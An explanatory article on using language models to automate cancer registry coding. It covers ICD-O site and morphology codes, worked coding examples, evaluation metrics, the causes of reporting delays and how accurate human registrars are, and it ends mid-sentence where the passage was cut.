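# Automating cancer registry coding with language models: reporting delays, coder workload and the accuracy required

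## What a cancer registry codes from a pathology report

A cancer registry keeps a structured record of each new cancer in a given population. Health ministries, hospitals and researchers use these records to work out how many people get cancer, which kinds, whether the numbers are rising and how long patients live after diagnosis. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), estimated about 20 million new cases worldwide in 2022 and expects more than 35 million a year by 2050 if current rates hold. Both figures are based on registry data (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration*).

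Most of the information a cancer registry needs arrives as prose. A pathologist examines tissue under a microscope and describes it in wording that varies between pathologists and laboratories. Before the case can be counted, a trained registrar reads the description and picks codes from a standard list, one for where in the body the tumour started and another for the kind of tumour. The US Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results program (SEER), a federally funded network of registries, already uses machine learning to extract site and cell type from electronic pathology reports. In their own pilot in China, Ding and colleagues found that a large language model coded about as well as expert registrars. How far a registry can trust such a system depends a good deal on what the codes are and what happens to them afterwards.

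### Registries and the path of a case

There are two main types of registry. A hospital registry covers the patients of one hospital or hospital group. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Registries*, a training page for US registrars, lists its goals as patient care, professional education, administration and clinical research. A population-based registry covers every new case among the people who live in a defined area, whichever hospital treated them. It can use the number of residents as a denominator to calculate a rate, which a hospital cannot do from its own patients. A hospital's lung cancer numbers may double because it hired a well-known surgeon, but if they double among the residents of a state, then either the disease or the way doctors find it has changed.

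The National Cancer Database holds about 29 million hospital records from more than 1,500 treatment centres in the United States and Puerto Rico, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Surveillance Programs and Registries in the United States*, but it can't yield incidence rates because it isn't population-based. SEER is population-based and can yield them, although it covers areas with only 48% of the US population. Coverage varies widely elsewhere. Ding and colleagues count 2,806 population-based registries in China, covering more than 98% of the population, and almost 40 countries with none.

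Over 90% of reportable tumours reach population-based registries through pathology laboratories, according to *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (2024). Hospital and death records supply others. A tumour is reportable if the law or the registry's rules require someone to record it. In Western Australia, for example, pathology providers must by law notify the state registry of malignant cancers.

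In the hospital, a registrar then compiles an abstract, a structured summary of one patient's cancer drawn from the whole medical record. For SEER registries, it includes the patient's demographic details, the tumour's site and cell type, its stage, the first course of treatment and later follow-up on whether the patient is alive. The hospital sends the abstract to a central registry, typically one per state in the US. The central registry may by then hold several documents about the same tumour, such as abstracts from two hospitals and four reports that laboratories sent directly. Its staff merge them into a single record, a step called consolidation. The consolidated records go to a national program and many then go to IARC, which checks them and converts the codes to a common form before publishing international comparisons.

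The division of work varies by country. In Western Australia, coders at the health department read the laboratory notifications and assign the codes themselves. *Cancer staging data collection using rules-based natural language processing for entity extraction* (2026) describes how, when information is missing, they check any further pathology reports, radiology reports, discharge summaries and letters between doctors that they can access. So "automating the coding" can refer to a hospital registrar's work on a full medical record or a central coder's work on a laboratory report alone, and a system that does well with one may not do well with the other.

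### The structure of an ICD-O code

Registries take their codes from the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology (ICD-O), which WHO first published in 1976. WHO's general disease classification, ICD-10, is too coarse for cancer. The manual for the third edition of ICD-O, *International Classification of Diseases for Oncology* (Fritz, Percy and colleagues, 2013), gives the example of two lung cancers, an adenocarcinoma (which grows from gland-forming cells) and a squamous cell carcinoma (which grows from flat lining cells). Under ICD-10 both are C34.9. In ICD-O they share the site code C34.9, but the tumour itself is coded 8140/3 for the adenocarcinoma and 8070/3 for the squamous cell carcinoma.

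The site code, called the topography code, consists of the letter C, two digits for the organ, a point, and a digit for the part of the organ. For example, C50 is the breast and C50.4 is its upper-outer quadrant. A final 9 usually means that the part is unknown, and a final 8 usually means that the tumour overlaps several parts and nobody can tell where it began.

The tumour itself gets a morphology code, which has four digits for the cell type, a slash, and one digit for behaviour:

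- /0 is benign
- /1 is uncertain whether benign or malignant
- /2 is in situ, meaning malignant cells that have not yet invaded the tissue around them
- /3 is malignant, at the place where the tumour arose
- /6 is malignant, at a place to which the tumour has spread
- /9 is malignant, uncertain whether it arose there or spread there

The behaviour digit can be combined freely with the cell type code, so 8140/0 is an adenoma, 8140/2 an adenocarcinoma in situ, 8140/3 an adenocarcinoma and 8140/6 an adenocarcinoma that has spread from elsewhere. Most registries collect only /2 and /3, and the second worked example below should show why cancer registries generally do not use /6 or /9.

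Registrars also record a tumour's grade and laterality. Grade describes how much the tumour cells differ from normal tissue. In the ICD-O manual it is a sixth morphology digit, from 1 (well differentiated, close to normal) to 4 (undifferentiated), so a poorly differentiated squamous cell carcinoma in the upper lobe of the lung is coded C34.1 8070/33. US registrars now use a separate grade manual. Laterality, the side of the body, is not part of the ICD-O code, and the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Program Coding and Staging Manual 2021* (2021) treats it as a separate data item.

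*Development of message passing-based graph convolutional networks for classifying cancer pathology reports* (2024) used data from four US registries. The data contained 70 main sites, 324 subsites, 572 cell types, 7 values for laterality, 4 for behaviour and 9 for grade. Subsite and cell type alone allow about 185,000 pairings. Most of these never occur, and registries use automatic rules called edit checks to flag implausible pairings.

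Almost all of the 460 registries that contributed to an IARC compendium of world cancer incidence coded to the third edition of the classification, ICD-O-3, according to Znaor, Rous and Ferlay in *Classification and coding*. The fourth edition extends cell-type codes from four characters to five, which makes room for tumours that pathologists define by their molecular features. National Cancer Registry Ireland announced its early adoption in *NCRI among the first cancer registries worldwide to implement ICD-O-4*. North America is keeping the third edition for now. *Guidelines for the 2027 ICD-O-3.2 Histology Code and Behavior Update* (2026), from NAACCR, which coordinates registry standards in the US and Canada, leaves the fourth edition's changes out of the 2027 rules.

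### Coding an easy report

Suppose a laboratory sends this (invented) diagnosis: left breast, upper outer quadrant, core needle biopsy, invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2.

For a grade 2 invasive ductal carcinoma in the upper-outer quadrant of the left breast, the registrar first codes the site. The breast is C50, and the quadrant makes it C50.4. The registrar then codes the cell type, which is 8500 for ductal carcinoma, and adds the behaviour digit 3 because the tumour is invasive. Ductal carcinoma in situ would be 8500/2. The side is recorded as left, and the grade goes in its own field. The result is C50.4, 8500/3, left, grade 2. *Coding Primary Site and Tumour Morphology* (Dimitrova, 2018), a set of European training slides, shows the same registry row without the side.

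Small changes in wording make this coding less mechanical. Many pathologists write "2 o'clock" instead of naming the quadrant. On a left breast, 2 o'clock is in the upper-outer quadrant, but on a right breast it is in the upper-inner quadrant, C50.2, so a system that misreads the side also gets the site wrong. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Program Coding and Staging Manual 2004* (2004) assigned a single tumour at exactly 12 o'clock, on the line between two quadrants, to C50.8, and several tumours in different quadrants to C50.9. Coders can't work out these conventions from medical knowledge and have to learn them from the manual.

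The ICD-O manual has many more such rules. "Squamous cell carcinoma of the arm" is coded to the skin of the arm, C44.6, and not to the arm in general, C76.4, because that type of tumour comes from skin. When a diagnosis contains two adjectives with different codes and no single code covers both, the coder takes the numerically higher one. A carcinoma "of the tip and ventral surface of the tongue" is C02.8, an overlapping tumour, whereas a carcinoma "of the tip of the tongue extending to involve the ventral surface" is C02.1, the code for the tip. The two phrases describe much the same area, but the code depends on whether the pathologist named a point of origin.

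### Coding a hard one

Now take a second invented diagnosis: left lower lobe of lung, needle biopsy, adenocarcinoma, consistent with spread from the patient's known colon cancer.

Someone who codes the most prominent words will write C34.3 (lower lobe of the lung), 8140/3 (adenocarcinoma), left. The cell type is right, but the site and side are wrong because the cancer started in the colon. The primary site is where the tumour originated, which the National Cancer Institute's *Definition of Primary Site*, written for trainees, notes is not necessarily where the biopsy was taken. The correct codes are C18.9 (colon) and 8140/3, with no side because the colon is not a paired organ.

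A pathologist might properly code the same specimen as C34.3, 8140/6. Fritz and colleagues explain that pathologists want to keep track of specimens, while registrars want to identify the primary tumour. The /6 means the tumour is metastatic, so the site code beside it is not the site of origin. Registries do not use /6 because they record a tumour only at the site where it began. If the colon cancer is already on file, the lung biopsy adds no new case.

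Edit checks offer little protection here. Adenocarcinoma is common in the lung, so C34.3 with 8140/3 passes any test of whether site and cell type are compatible.

The code C18.9 also does not specify which part of the colon the tumour is in. The registrar cannot determine this from the biopsy report and so checks the rest of the record, where sources may conflict. The National Cancer Institute's *Sources to Use to Determine Primary Site* gives an example in which imaging places the tumour in the sigmoid colon and the surgeon's operative report places it in the descending colon. For a colon tumour that a surgeon has removed, the operative report ranks first, the pathology report second and imaging third, so the registrar codes the descending colon, C18.6. For breast cancer, the 2004 SEER manual ranked the pathology report first. A system that reads only pathology reports will therefore disagree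 with the registry on some colon cancers, even if it reads every report correctly.

Sometimes the record doesn't identify the primary site either. Registries code a carcinoma that has spread to the lung from an unknown origin as C80.9 (unknown primary site) with morphology code 8010/3.

### One report, one tumour

These examples involve both report-level coding, which identifies the codes a single document supports, and case-level coding, which identifies the right codes for the tumour given everything the registry holds about it.

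The laboratory might issue three reports on the breast cancer patient described above. The first, on a small biopsy, reads only "invasive carcinoma, left breast", which is coded C50.9 and 8010/3. The second, after surgery, includes the quadrant and the cell type, and is coded C50.4 and 8500/3. The third describes carcinoma in a lymph node from the armpit, and someone who mistook the specimen's location for the tumour's primary site would write C77.3. Of these three site codes for one tumour, the first two are reasonable readings of their reports, but only C50.4 belongs in the statistics.

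Before choosing codes, a registrar has to decide whether the reports concern the same tumour. A second breast tumour some years after the first may be a recurrence or a new cancer, and the decision affects how many cancers are counted. US registrars follow *Solid Tumor Rules* (Dickie, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which has separate instructions for telling one primary tumour from several, for the timing of later tumours at the same site, and for ambiguous wording. The rules on multiple tumours differ between countries, so a system trained on one country's records will learn that country's way of counting.

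The distinction also affects how researchers test software. They need a reference standard, the set of codes that they treat as correct, and the easiest source is the registry's own finished records. The four-registry study took its labels from these records, so each report carried the codes of the tumour it belonged to. The lymph node report above would therefore be labelled C50.4, although its text never mentions the quadrant, and software that sensibly left the quadrant unspecified would be marked wrong. Software could also learn that cancerous armpit nodes mostly come from the breast and always code them as breast, which would raise its score but miscode patients whose tumours started elsewhere. In *Using case-level context to classify cancer pathology reports*, Gao, Alawad and colleagues (2020) instead let the software use the other reports from the same case.

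### How to score a system that assigns codes

Text classifiers and large language models both come up often in this field. A text classifier learns from reports that people have already coded, then scores every code on a fixed list for each new report. A large language model learns from a very large body of general text and produces text as output. It can follow written instructions and needs no registry data to start, but it can also produce a code that does not exist.

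The same measures apply to both. For example, a system might assign one code to each of 100 breast cancer reports, each with one correct cell type.

| Cell type | Reports with this code | Times the system assigned it | Of those, correct | Precision | Recall | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal, 8500/3 | 80 | 85 | 78 | 92% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| Lobular, 8520/3 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 86% | 80% | 20% | 0.83 |
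| Mucinous, 8480/3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% | 0.33 |

Accuracy is the share of all reports with the right code: 78 + 12 + 1 out of 100, or 91%.

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each code. Precision is the share of the system's uses of a code that were correct (78 of 85 for ductal). Recall is the share of reports needing the code that received it (78 of 80). The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. It matters most when the task is to find reportable cancers, because a cancer missed at that step is not processed further. In the 2024 reportability study, the system identified 98% of the truly reportable reports, a false-negative rate of 2%.

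F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. It is low if either is low. For example, the mucinous row has perfect precision but low recall, so its F1 is only 0.33.

There are two common ways to average F1 over many codes. The micro-average pools all the reports before calculating, so each report counts equally. When every report gets exactly one code, it equals accuracy, here 0.91. The macro-average is the mean of the F1 scores for each code, so each code counts equally however rare it is. Here it is (0.95 + 0.83 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.70. The system missed four of the five mucinous cancers, which barely shows in the 0.91.

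The macro-average is also flawed because many of the hundreds of cell types will have only a few test reports, so one lucky guess can greatly change a code's F1. Cancers too rare to appear in the test set do not affect the score.

A score can also look better than it is when it covers only the main site. A system that answers C50.9 for every breast cancer always gets the organ right but rarely the quadrant, so a result for the 70 main sites is not comparable with a result for the 324 subsites. Scoring each item separately, as researchers often do, can also flatter a system, because a registry needs the whole record to be right. If a system gets the site right in 95% of reports and the cell type right in 90%, it gets both right in 85% to 90% of reports, depending on how often the two errors fall on the same report.

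## Where the time goes between diagnosis and published statistics

One reason registries consider automated coding is speed. US cancer figures come out more than two years after the year they describe, and registrars assign most codes by hand, so manual coding may seem to be the cause of the delay. In 2023 the trade magazine For The Record reported that SEER hoped to use AI to assign codes from pathology reports and cut its data release time from three years to three months.

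Coding is a small part of the delay between diagnosis and publication. For most of that time, nobody is working on the case. Registrars spend an hour or more on each case, but probably only a minute or two of that on the site and cell-type codes.

### The SEER calendar

SEER registries send their cases to the National Cancer Institute each November, 22 months after the diagnosis year ends, and the institute publishes the figures the following spring. In the latest round, registries first reported 2023 diagnoses in November 2025, and the data were published in April 2026, according to the institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay*. *Toward real-time reporting of cancer incidence* (Chen, Negoita and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard publication time as 27.5 months after the end of the diagnosis year.

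For most cases the delay is longer than 27.5 months, because that figure is counted from the end of the diagnosis year. A case diagnosed on 31 December 2023 entered the published figures about 27.5 months later, and one diagnosed on 1 January 2023 about 39.5 months later. If diagnoses fall evenly through the year, the average delay is about 33.5 months.

Forecasters estimate cases for the years without published data. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) projects 2,114,850 new US cases for 2026, using incidence data through 2022.

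With each release, SEER revises the published counts for all earlier years, because registries have found more cases, discovered that two cases belong to one person, or moved a tumour to a different primary site. The count for the newest year is typically about 4% below its eventual total.

### Correcting for cases that have not arrived

Statisticians handle the shortfall with delay adjustment:

adjusted count = reported count × delay factor

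The delay factor is 1 divided by the share of cases that registries have usually reported by that point. If the usual share is 96%, the factor is 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04. A registry that has reported 4,800 cases then gets an adjusted count of 5,000.

Analysts estimate how much the newest year's count will change by assuming it will follow the pattern of earlier diagnosis years, whose counts changed between the first submission and later ones. NAACCR's *Delay Adjustment* (2026) describes separate adjustment factors for each cancer site, registry, age group, race, ethnicity and diagnosis year. Registries delete cases as well as add them, so each factor reflects the net change. The adjustment starts from the number of cases actually reported, so a real fall in diagnoses, like the one in 2020 during the pandemic, does not distort it.

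Delay-adjustment factors vary a good deal by place. In a worked example in NAACCR's *Identify and Implement Best Practices for Cancer Registry Operations* (2021), the national factor is 1.041 and one state's is 1.018, so that state's first report was missing less than 2% of its eventual cases. SEER puts the average adjustment for its April release closer to 3% than 4%.

A registry that automates its coding could at first overestimate its cases when it adjusts for reporting delay. Suppose it used to have 96% of its cases by November and now has 99%. The old adjustment factor of 1.04 would make the adjusted count about 3% too high, and cancer would seem to have risen by 3% in the year readers care about most. The factors would reflect the change after a few more submissions, but until then someone has to tell the statisticians that the workflow has changed.

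### Months in a hospital holding file

In *Toward Timely Data for Cancer Research*, Jabour, Dixon and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 certified registrars who reported to Indiana's state registry and asked how long each step took. Half of the registrars reported for hospitals with 300 beds or more.

The registrars spent about an hour a day looking for new cancers in pathology reports, and about a day a month going through lists of diagnosis codes, in which only 2.5% to 11% of the cases were reportable. They deliberately held each new cancer in a "suspense file" for three to six months, because the abstract has to describe treatment that the patient has not yet had when the cancer is found.

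Each abstract took 45 to 90 minutes to complete. The hospital then kept it until the next batch was due at the state registry, and sending a batch took less than 15 minutes. Indiana set the reporting frequency by caseload: monthly for hospitals with 300 or more cases a year, every other month for 150 to 299, quarterly for 60 to 149, and once a year for the rest. At the busier hospitals, a finished abstract waited about 15 days. At the smallest, the average wait would be six months if registrars finished abstracts evenly through the year.

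Hospitals used the same holding period for every cancer, although treatment starts at different times. Jabour and colleagues therefore simulated a workflow in which the hospital's electronic record alerts the registrar when a treatment appears. The workflow also included electronic case finding from pathology reports, access to other hospitals' records and a way to message registrars elsewhere. The average time to report a case fell from 138.6 days to 51.8, mostly because of the alerts. The workflow did not include automated coding.

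The 87 days are probably too low. Jabour and colleagues used national average times from diagnosis to the start of treatment, which were 24 days for breast cancer, 26 for lung and 37 for colorectal. A full abstract covers the whole first course, and NAACCR's *Assessment of Central Cancer Registry Timeliness and Reporting Standards* (2018) notes that first-course treatment can now begin as late as 18 months after diagnosis. The registrars interviewed also gave estimates rather than measured times. Still, their estimates would have to be very wrong for an hour of abstracting to add more delay than the months a case waits in a file.

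Indiana's hospital figures, combined with SEER's calendar, give a rough timeline for a patient diagnosed on 1 July 2023 at a hospital that reports monthly.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Case waits in the hospital's suspense file | 3 to 6 months |
| Registrar compiles the abstract | 45 to 90 minutes |
| Abstract waits for the monthly batch | about 15 days |
| Case is at the state registry until the November 2025 submission | 21.5 to 24.5 months |
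| National Cancer Institute prepares the April 2026 release | 5.5 months |
| Total | 33.5 months |

The largest item by far begins after the hospital has finished its work.

### What the central registry waits for

Central registries spend part of those two years waiting for hospitals that report late. NAACCR's task force on timeliness surveyed US and Canadian registries in 2015. Most required hospitals to report within six months of diagnosis, but only 46% said at least 80% of their cases arrived by the state's deadline, and 28% said fewer than half did.

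Registries also wait for cases that no hospital will report, which reach them through independent laboratories, doctors' offices or death certificates. Twelve months after the end of a diagnosis year, registries had on average about 80% of the cases they would have at 23 months. The late cases are often poorly documented. The task force found that the share of cases with a known stage fell between the two dates, probably because so many of the added cases came from sources that don't record stage.

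Many pathology reports, however, arrive almost at once. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which funds most US state registries, has set up daily reporting from 78 laboratories, according to its *Advancing Electronic Reporting*. Registries then process the reports on different schedules. For NAACCR's *A Six Sigma Lean Green Belt Analysis of Electronic Pathology Reporting* (2021), a team of students and registry experts interviewed staff at four state registries. One registry ran its software on reports within five days of receiving them, while another ran it once a year. Two of the four created cases from pathology reports only after processing every other source.

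NAACCR's focus groups confirmed that registries put off creating a case until the full abstract arrives, even when they have had the pathology report for months. One reason is that a case opened from a pathology report has to be updated when the abstract arrives, and registry software handles updates poorly. In the 2015 survey, 11 registries said that staff entered all such changes by hand.

Merging and checking records also take a lot of work. In a 2011 survey of 24 central registries, *Workload and Time Management in Central Cancer Registries*, four activities took up about half of the workload: abstracting at the registry, checking records by eye, consolidating cases and resolving failed edit checks. Registrars choose some codes during all four, but a system that codes single reports would not do any of them.

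### How much of the work is coding

Coding could still delay the statistics if cases wait in a backlog. In a registry with too few staff, a case that needs an hour of work may wait months for its turn, and saving staff time shortens that wait. NAACCR lists a shortage of trained staff among the known causes of delay, along with consolidation, long courses of treatment and state reporting laws.

*Cancer Registrar Workload and Staffing Study* (Hailer, Miller and Chapman, 2024), a survey of US hospital registries for the National Cancer Registrars Association, found a staff shortage. It drew replies from 237 registry leads and 290 registrars. Of the registries, 24.7% had vacancies, and 87.6% of the leads worried about recruiting well-trained staff. Of the registrars, 17.8% planned to leave the profession within five years. In 2022, 41.3% of registries finished more than three quarters of their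 cases within six months, up from 30.3% in 2019, but 28.6% finished a quarter or fewer. Roughly 1,000 leads received the survey, so most did not answer, and those who did may not be typical.

Leads estimated that abstracting takes about an hour for a simple case and 1.5 to 1.75 hours for a complicated one. Registrars gave higher estimates of 1.25 and 2.5 hours. The average caseload was 441 cases a year per full-time post, so by the registrars' estimates, abstracting takes between 550 and 1,100 hours, or a quarter to a half of a working year. Finding cases, following up patients, committee work and accreditation take much of the rest.

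The closest evidence on how long coding alone takes comes from two of the four state registries in the pathology reporting study. At one, staff screened and coded 40 to 50 laboratory reports an hour, or 72 to 90 seconds each. At the other, they processed two to six an hour, or 10 to 30 minutes each, because their software required a full abstract record for every report. Most of the extra time went on filling in the many fields that a pathology report doesn't cover.

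If choosing site and cell type takes about 72 to 90 seconds of a one- to two-and-a-half-hour abstract, it accounts for roughly 1% to 2.5% of the work. The comparison is crude because the figures come from different kinds of registry, and a registrar who is unsure where a colon cancer began will also read the surgeon's notes. But even if coding took three times as long, it would account for less than 8% of the work.

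Registrars spend the rest of the time finding and reconciling records. The Indiana registrars had to contact another facility for 10% to 40% of their cases, and some went in person because staff there were reluctant to release information by phone. One person interviewed by Hailer and colleagues estimated that the average abstract contains data from eight or nine facilities.

Automation would also save only a modest amount of time at a central registry. The registry that coded 40 to 50 reports an hour handled more than 40,000 a year, which comes to 800 to 1,000 hours, or about half a full-time post. Automation would save that time only if staff stopped checking the results. Three of the four registries already had eMaRC Plus, free CDC software that assigns codes automatically. NAACCR concluded that the available free programs neither reduced processing time nor improved data quality, partly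 because the codes were so unreliable that staff reviewed them anyway.

### Submitting earlier, with fewer fields

SEER registries submit data in February and November, so SEER could count a year's cancers 2, 10, 14 or 22 months after the year ends. Its official statistics use the 22-month count, so the figures drawn from a November submission leave out the year that ended 10 months earlier.

SEER already publishes preliminary rates for some areas, using data submitted 14 months after the diagnosis year ends. In July 2026 it posted rates for 2024, drawn from the February 2026 submission, nine months before the official figures are due. To be included, a registry needed several years of February data, at least 95% of its 2024 cases, and a stable ratio between its past February and November counts. Eleven registries qualified, covering about 22% of the US population. The average delay adjustment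 was around 9%, three times that of the official release, so the estimates depend much more on the assumption that reporting patterns haven't changed. In 7 of 60 combinations of cancer site and sex, adding the 2024 data produced an apparent change in trend, which SEER warns may not hold in the official release in April 2027.

SEER also collects cases two months after the year ends, which Chen and colleagues call "real-time" reporting. For February 2026, SEER asked registries for all cases diagnosed up to 31 December 2025, allowed errors in the records, and restricted the 2025 cases to in-house research (SEER, 2026). Chen and colleagues plan to build these early cases from electronic pathology reports, using machine learning to fill in the core items. In a pilot registry, rates from early submissions came close to the 22-month rates after delay adjustment. SEER is starting with the registries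 that looked most promising and were willing to change how they work, so early reporting may be harder for the others.

An early count can be quick because it needs few fields. To count a new cancer, a registry needs the patient's identity and residence, the date of diagnosis, and the tumour's site, cell type, behaviour and side. It can add treatment later, and registries that described their early use of data to the 2018 task force also left out stage. One registry's minimal record had seven items: residence, primary site, cell type, date of birth, date of diagnosis, sex and race.

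Laboratory reports lack some of the details a registry needs. When a laboratory was the only source, staff at one of the four state registries had to contact doctors for demographic details. Without an address, a registry can't tell whether the patient belongs in its population, however good its codes are.

Leaving out stage and treatment also loses more information for some cancers than for others. Among patients in 13 US registries who lived at least 90 days, surgery was the first treatment for 82% of breast cancers (on average 45 days after diagnosis), 84% of colorectal cancers (18 days) and 89% of melanomas (9 days). The registry could also have the pathologic stage by then, so it could send a nearly complete incidence record for these cancers within weeks. Surgery came first for only 37% of prostate and 27% of lung cancers.

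Registries in NAACCR's focus groups disagreed about submitting each case twice. Some feared it would double their workload, others thought the first submission would improve the data, and a few did not see the point of faster figures.

### Ireland, England and international comparisons

National Cancer Registry Ireland takes about two years to publish its statistics. It says in *Understanding cancer data reporting timelines* that the lag is "not a delay in reporting" but the time that careful work requires. Staff record a patient's primary treatment over about 12 months. They then remove duplicates, resolve conflicts between sources, confirm the cancer type and date, and check the records against international coding standards.

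The Irish registry puts final figures ahead of provisional ones, which usually undercount cases. It argues that little is lost by waiting because cancer risk in a population changes slowly, with ageing, smoking and obesity, so figures a few years old are still useful for planning. That is a good argument for deciding how many radiotherapy machines to buy, but a weaker one for sudden events. US case counts dropped sharply in 2020, and a health ministry that wanted to know which patients had gone undiagnosed could not wait two years to find out. Chen and colleagues give the need to monitor recent events as their reason for speeding up SEER.

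England's National Disease Registration Service publishes a Rapid Cancer Registration Dataset and a slower full registration. The rapid dataset comes mainly from information that hospitals routinely submit, and is meant for managing cancer services. The full registration draws on more sources, and registration staff check it more thoroughly. Researchers use it when they need precise incidence rates.

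Canadian registries handle late-reported cases the same way US registries do. The 2026 delay model drew on a pool of 69 eligible US and Canadian registries, so the two countries' statistics for recent years are comparable.

Worldwide comparisons take much longer to publish than national statistics. *Systematic review of population‐based bladder cancer registries* found that IARC's latest compendium of observed incidence covered 2008 to 2012, while SEER had already published cases through 2018.

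### What faster coding could shorten

If every US registry had a perfect automatic coder tomorrow and changed nothing else, statistics for cancers diagnosed in 2026 would still be published in April 2029, because patients would start treatment no sooner, hospitals would send their batches on the same dates, and SEER would still collect the data in November 2028. Hospital registries would save perhaps 20 to 25 hours of coding per 1,000 cases. Hailer and colleagues recommend about two full-time posts, or some 4,000 hours, for that many cases.

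A system that drafted the whole abstract, including stage and treatment, would cover far more of those hours, but it would need access to the same scattered records that registrars now track down.

A registry that received pathology reports every day, coded them automatically on arrival and opened cases immediately could have a provisional count within weeks. It would have to give up its rule of waiting for the abstract, get software that can merge the abstract in later, and find patients' addresses another way. With those changes, SEER's three months is a plausible target for a basic incidence count.

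The early count would also depend much more on the coder. By 22 months, a registrar has usually seen the surgeon's notes and later pathology reports, and has replaced the first biopsy's "invasive carcinoma, left breast" with a specific quadrant and cell type. At two months the registry may have only the biopsy, and any mistake the software makes in reading it goes into the statistics.

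## How much coding error cancer statistics can bear

Before it looks at any system, a registry should decide how accurate its codes must be. If it waits, it will probably adopt the first good-looking score as its requirement. A system that codes 95% of reports correctly might be better than the present staff, or it might double the count of a rare cancer.

The present staff are the obvious yardstick. Registrars misread reports and disagree with one another, and every published incidence curve already contains their mistakes.

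### How often registrars' codes hold up

Registries mostly measure human accuracy by re-abstraction, in which a second person recodes registered cases from their medical records and compares the results. Brewster, Crichton and Muir (1994), in *How accurate are Scottish cancer registration data?*, did this for a random sample of cancers registered in Scotland for 1990, and found records for 2,021 of them. The site codes came from ICD-9, an older general disease classification in which the first three digits of a code name the organ.

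When Brewster, Crichton and Muir rechecked cancer registrations from 1990, the recorded organ changed in 5.4% of cases. The full site code changed in 32%, mostly because the original staff had recorded only the organ when the medical record also named the part. The cell type changed in 28.3%, but in about half of those cases the record held no tissue evidence and the original coder had inferred the type from something like a chest X-ray. Excluding those cases, the figure was 14.5%. The researchers judged 2.8% of the registrations seriously wrong, meaning that the case did not belong in the 1990 data, for instance because the cancer had been diagnosed years earlier or the tumour was benign.

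The site codes were 68% or 94.6% accurate, depending on how many digits are checked, and 97.2% of the registrations had no serious error. A vendor's claim to match human accuracy means little unless the vendor specifies which of these measures it means.

Other audits give broadly similar figures, though each covers something narrower. *Quality assessment of the registration of vulvar and vaginal premalignant lesions*, from the Cancer Registry of Norway, found identical site codes in 92.7% of notifications and identical morphology codes in 88.9%, with major discrepancies in about 2% for each. For *An audit of the quality of cancer registration data* (Lapham and Waugh, 1992), a pathologist recoded 200 registrations from the Tayside region of Scotland and considered 11 of the differences serious, eight of them because of the site. In Iran, *Quality assessment of pathologic data in cancer registry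 centers based on ICD-O-3* compared the broad site groups assigned by pathology centres with those assigned by the registry. For reports that the pathology centres had coded, the two agreed on 98% of digestive cancers but only 88% of breast cancers.

These are rates of disagreement, and the second coder can be wrong too. If two people are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they will agree on only about 90% of cases. A system that agrees with registrars on 90% of cases may therefore be about as good as they are. But if the system learned from the same registrars' past records, it will have picked up some of their habits, and agreement will overstate its accuracy.

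Missing information in the text also limits how accurately any coder can work. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), two annotators judged whether each text in a sample of German tumour diagnoses contained enough information to support its code. For ICD-10, about 70% of the texts supported the full code, 19% supported part of it and 11% did not support even the three-character category. The missing information was usually the tumour's location or whether it was malignant. The annotators' agreement on these judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.63 and 0.70. A full pathology report contains more information than a diagnosis line, so the highest achievable accuracy should be higher, but it will still be below 100%.

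Human coders also have trouble with cell type. SEER's *Why New Rules Are Necessary* reports that its audits and reliability studies found growing inconsistency in histology codes, particularly for complex or mixed types, and in decisions about whether a patient had one cancer or several. In a reliability study, many registrars code the same real, de-identified cases. Each registry then discussed the items on which agreement with the preferred answer fell below a set level, such as 85%, according to SEER's *Reliability Studies*.

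Registrars match a careful second coder on the organ in about 93% to 95% of cases and on the cell type in about 85% to 89%, which gives a rough baseline for automated coding. A system that does clearly worse should not code without review, and one that does as well might still distort the statistics for reasons that overall agreement does not show.

### Automatic and manual codes in Lombardy, 1997

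In 1997 the Lombardy Cancer Registry in northern Italy introduced software called Open Registry to code cancers in the province of Varese automatically. Trained staff also registered the same population's cancers by hand from clinical records, pathology reports and death certificates, so a whole year of cancers was coded twice. *Consistency and accuracy of diagnostic cancer codes generated by automated registration* (Tagliabue, Maghini and colleagues, 2006) compared the two sets of results.

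Open Registry used codes that people had already assigned, from hospital discharge files, death certificates and pathology records, rather than reading free text. It translated the codes to ICD-9 and checked whether the sources named the same organ. If they differed, it dropped a vague code when another source had a specific one, and a metastasis code when another source had a compatible primary site. For example, it coded a patient as having colon cancer when the pathology report listed colon cancer, the discharge form listed colon cancer plus a secondary cancer, and the death certificate listed "ill-defined digestive site". The software accepted cases on which the sources then agreed, along with non-melanoma skin cancers that appeared only on a pathology report. It flagged the rest for staff.

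Of 5,027 cases, the system accepted 2,959 (59%) and flagged 2,068 (41%). In 49 of the accepted cases (1.6%), the system's organ code differed from the manual one.

That figure isn't comparable with the 5.4% in Scotland, which looks much worse, because the software had passed the hard cases to people. It accepted 83% of breast and thyroid cancers, 77% of lung and prostate cancers, 50% of melanomas, 40% of cancers of the female genital tract, 25% of cancers of the mouth and throat, and 13% of cancers with an ill-defined or metastatic site. The figure also covers only the three-digit site, not cell type, where the Scottish coders had most trouble.

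In 17 of the 49 errors, the software recorded metastases or an unspecified cancer where the staff had recorded a primary site. Tagliabue and colleagues explain that the staff had read the patient's entire clinical record, including the history and laboratory results, while the software had only the codes. A system that reads pathology reports one at a time would also lack the rest of the record.

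Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that automatic acceptance cuts the checking workload by 59%. That is probably an overestimate, since the remaining 41% of cases take the longest to check. They also describe their 98.4% agreement as close to that of earlier automated registries, which was 98.6% in Aarhus, Denmark, and 93.3% in both Ontario and the Veneto. But the error rate in Ontario and the Veneto, 6.7%, is about four times their 1.6%.

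A newer Italian comparison, *Quality control on digital cancer registration*, used a stricter reference standard. Two registrars independently assessed each of 1,801 cases from all available clinical documents, then agreed on an answer.

### How a wrong code changes a count

A miscoded cancer leaves one category and enters another. For any code, therefore:

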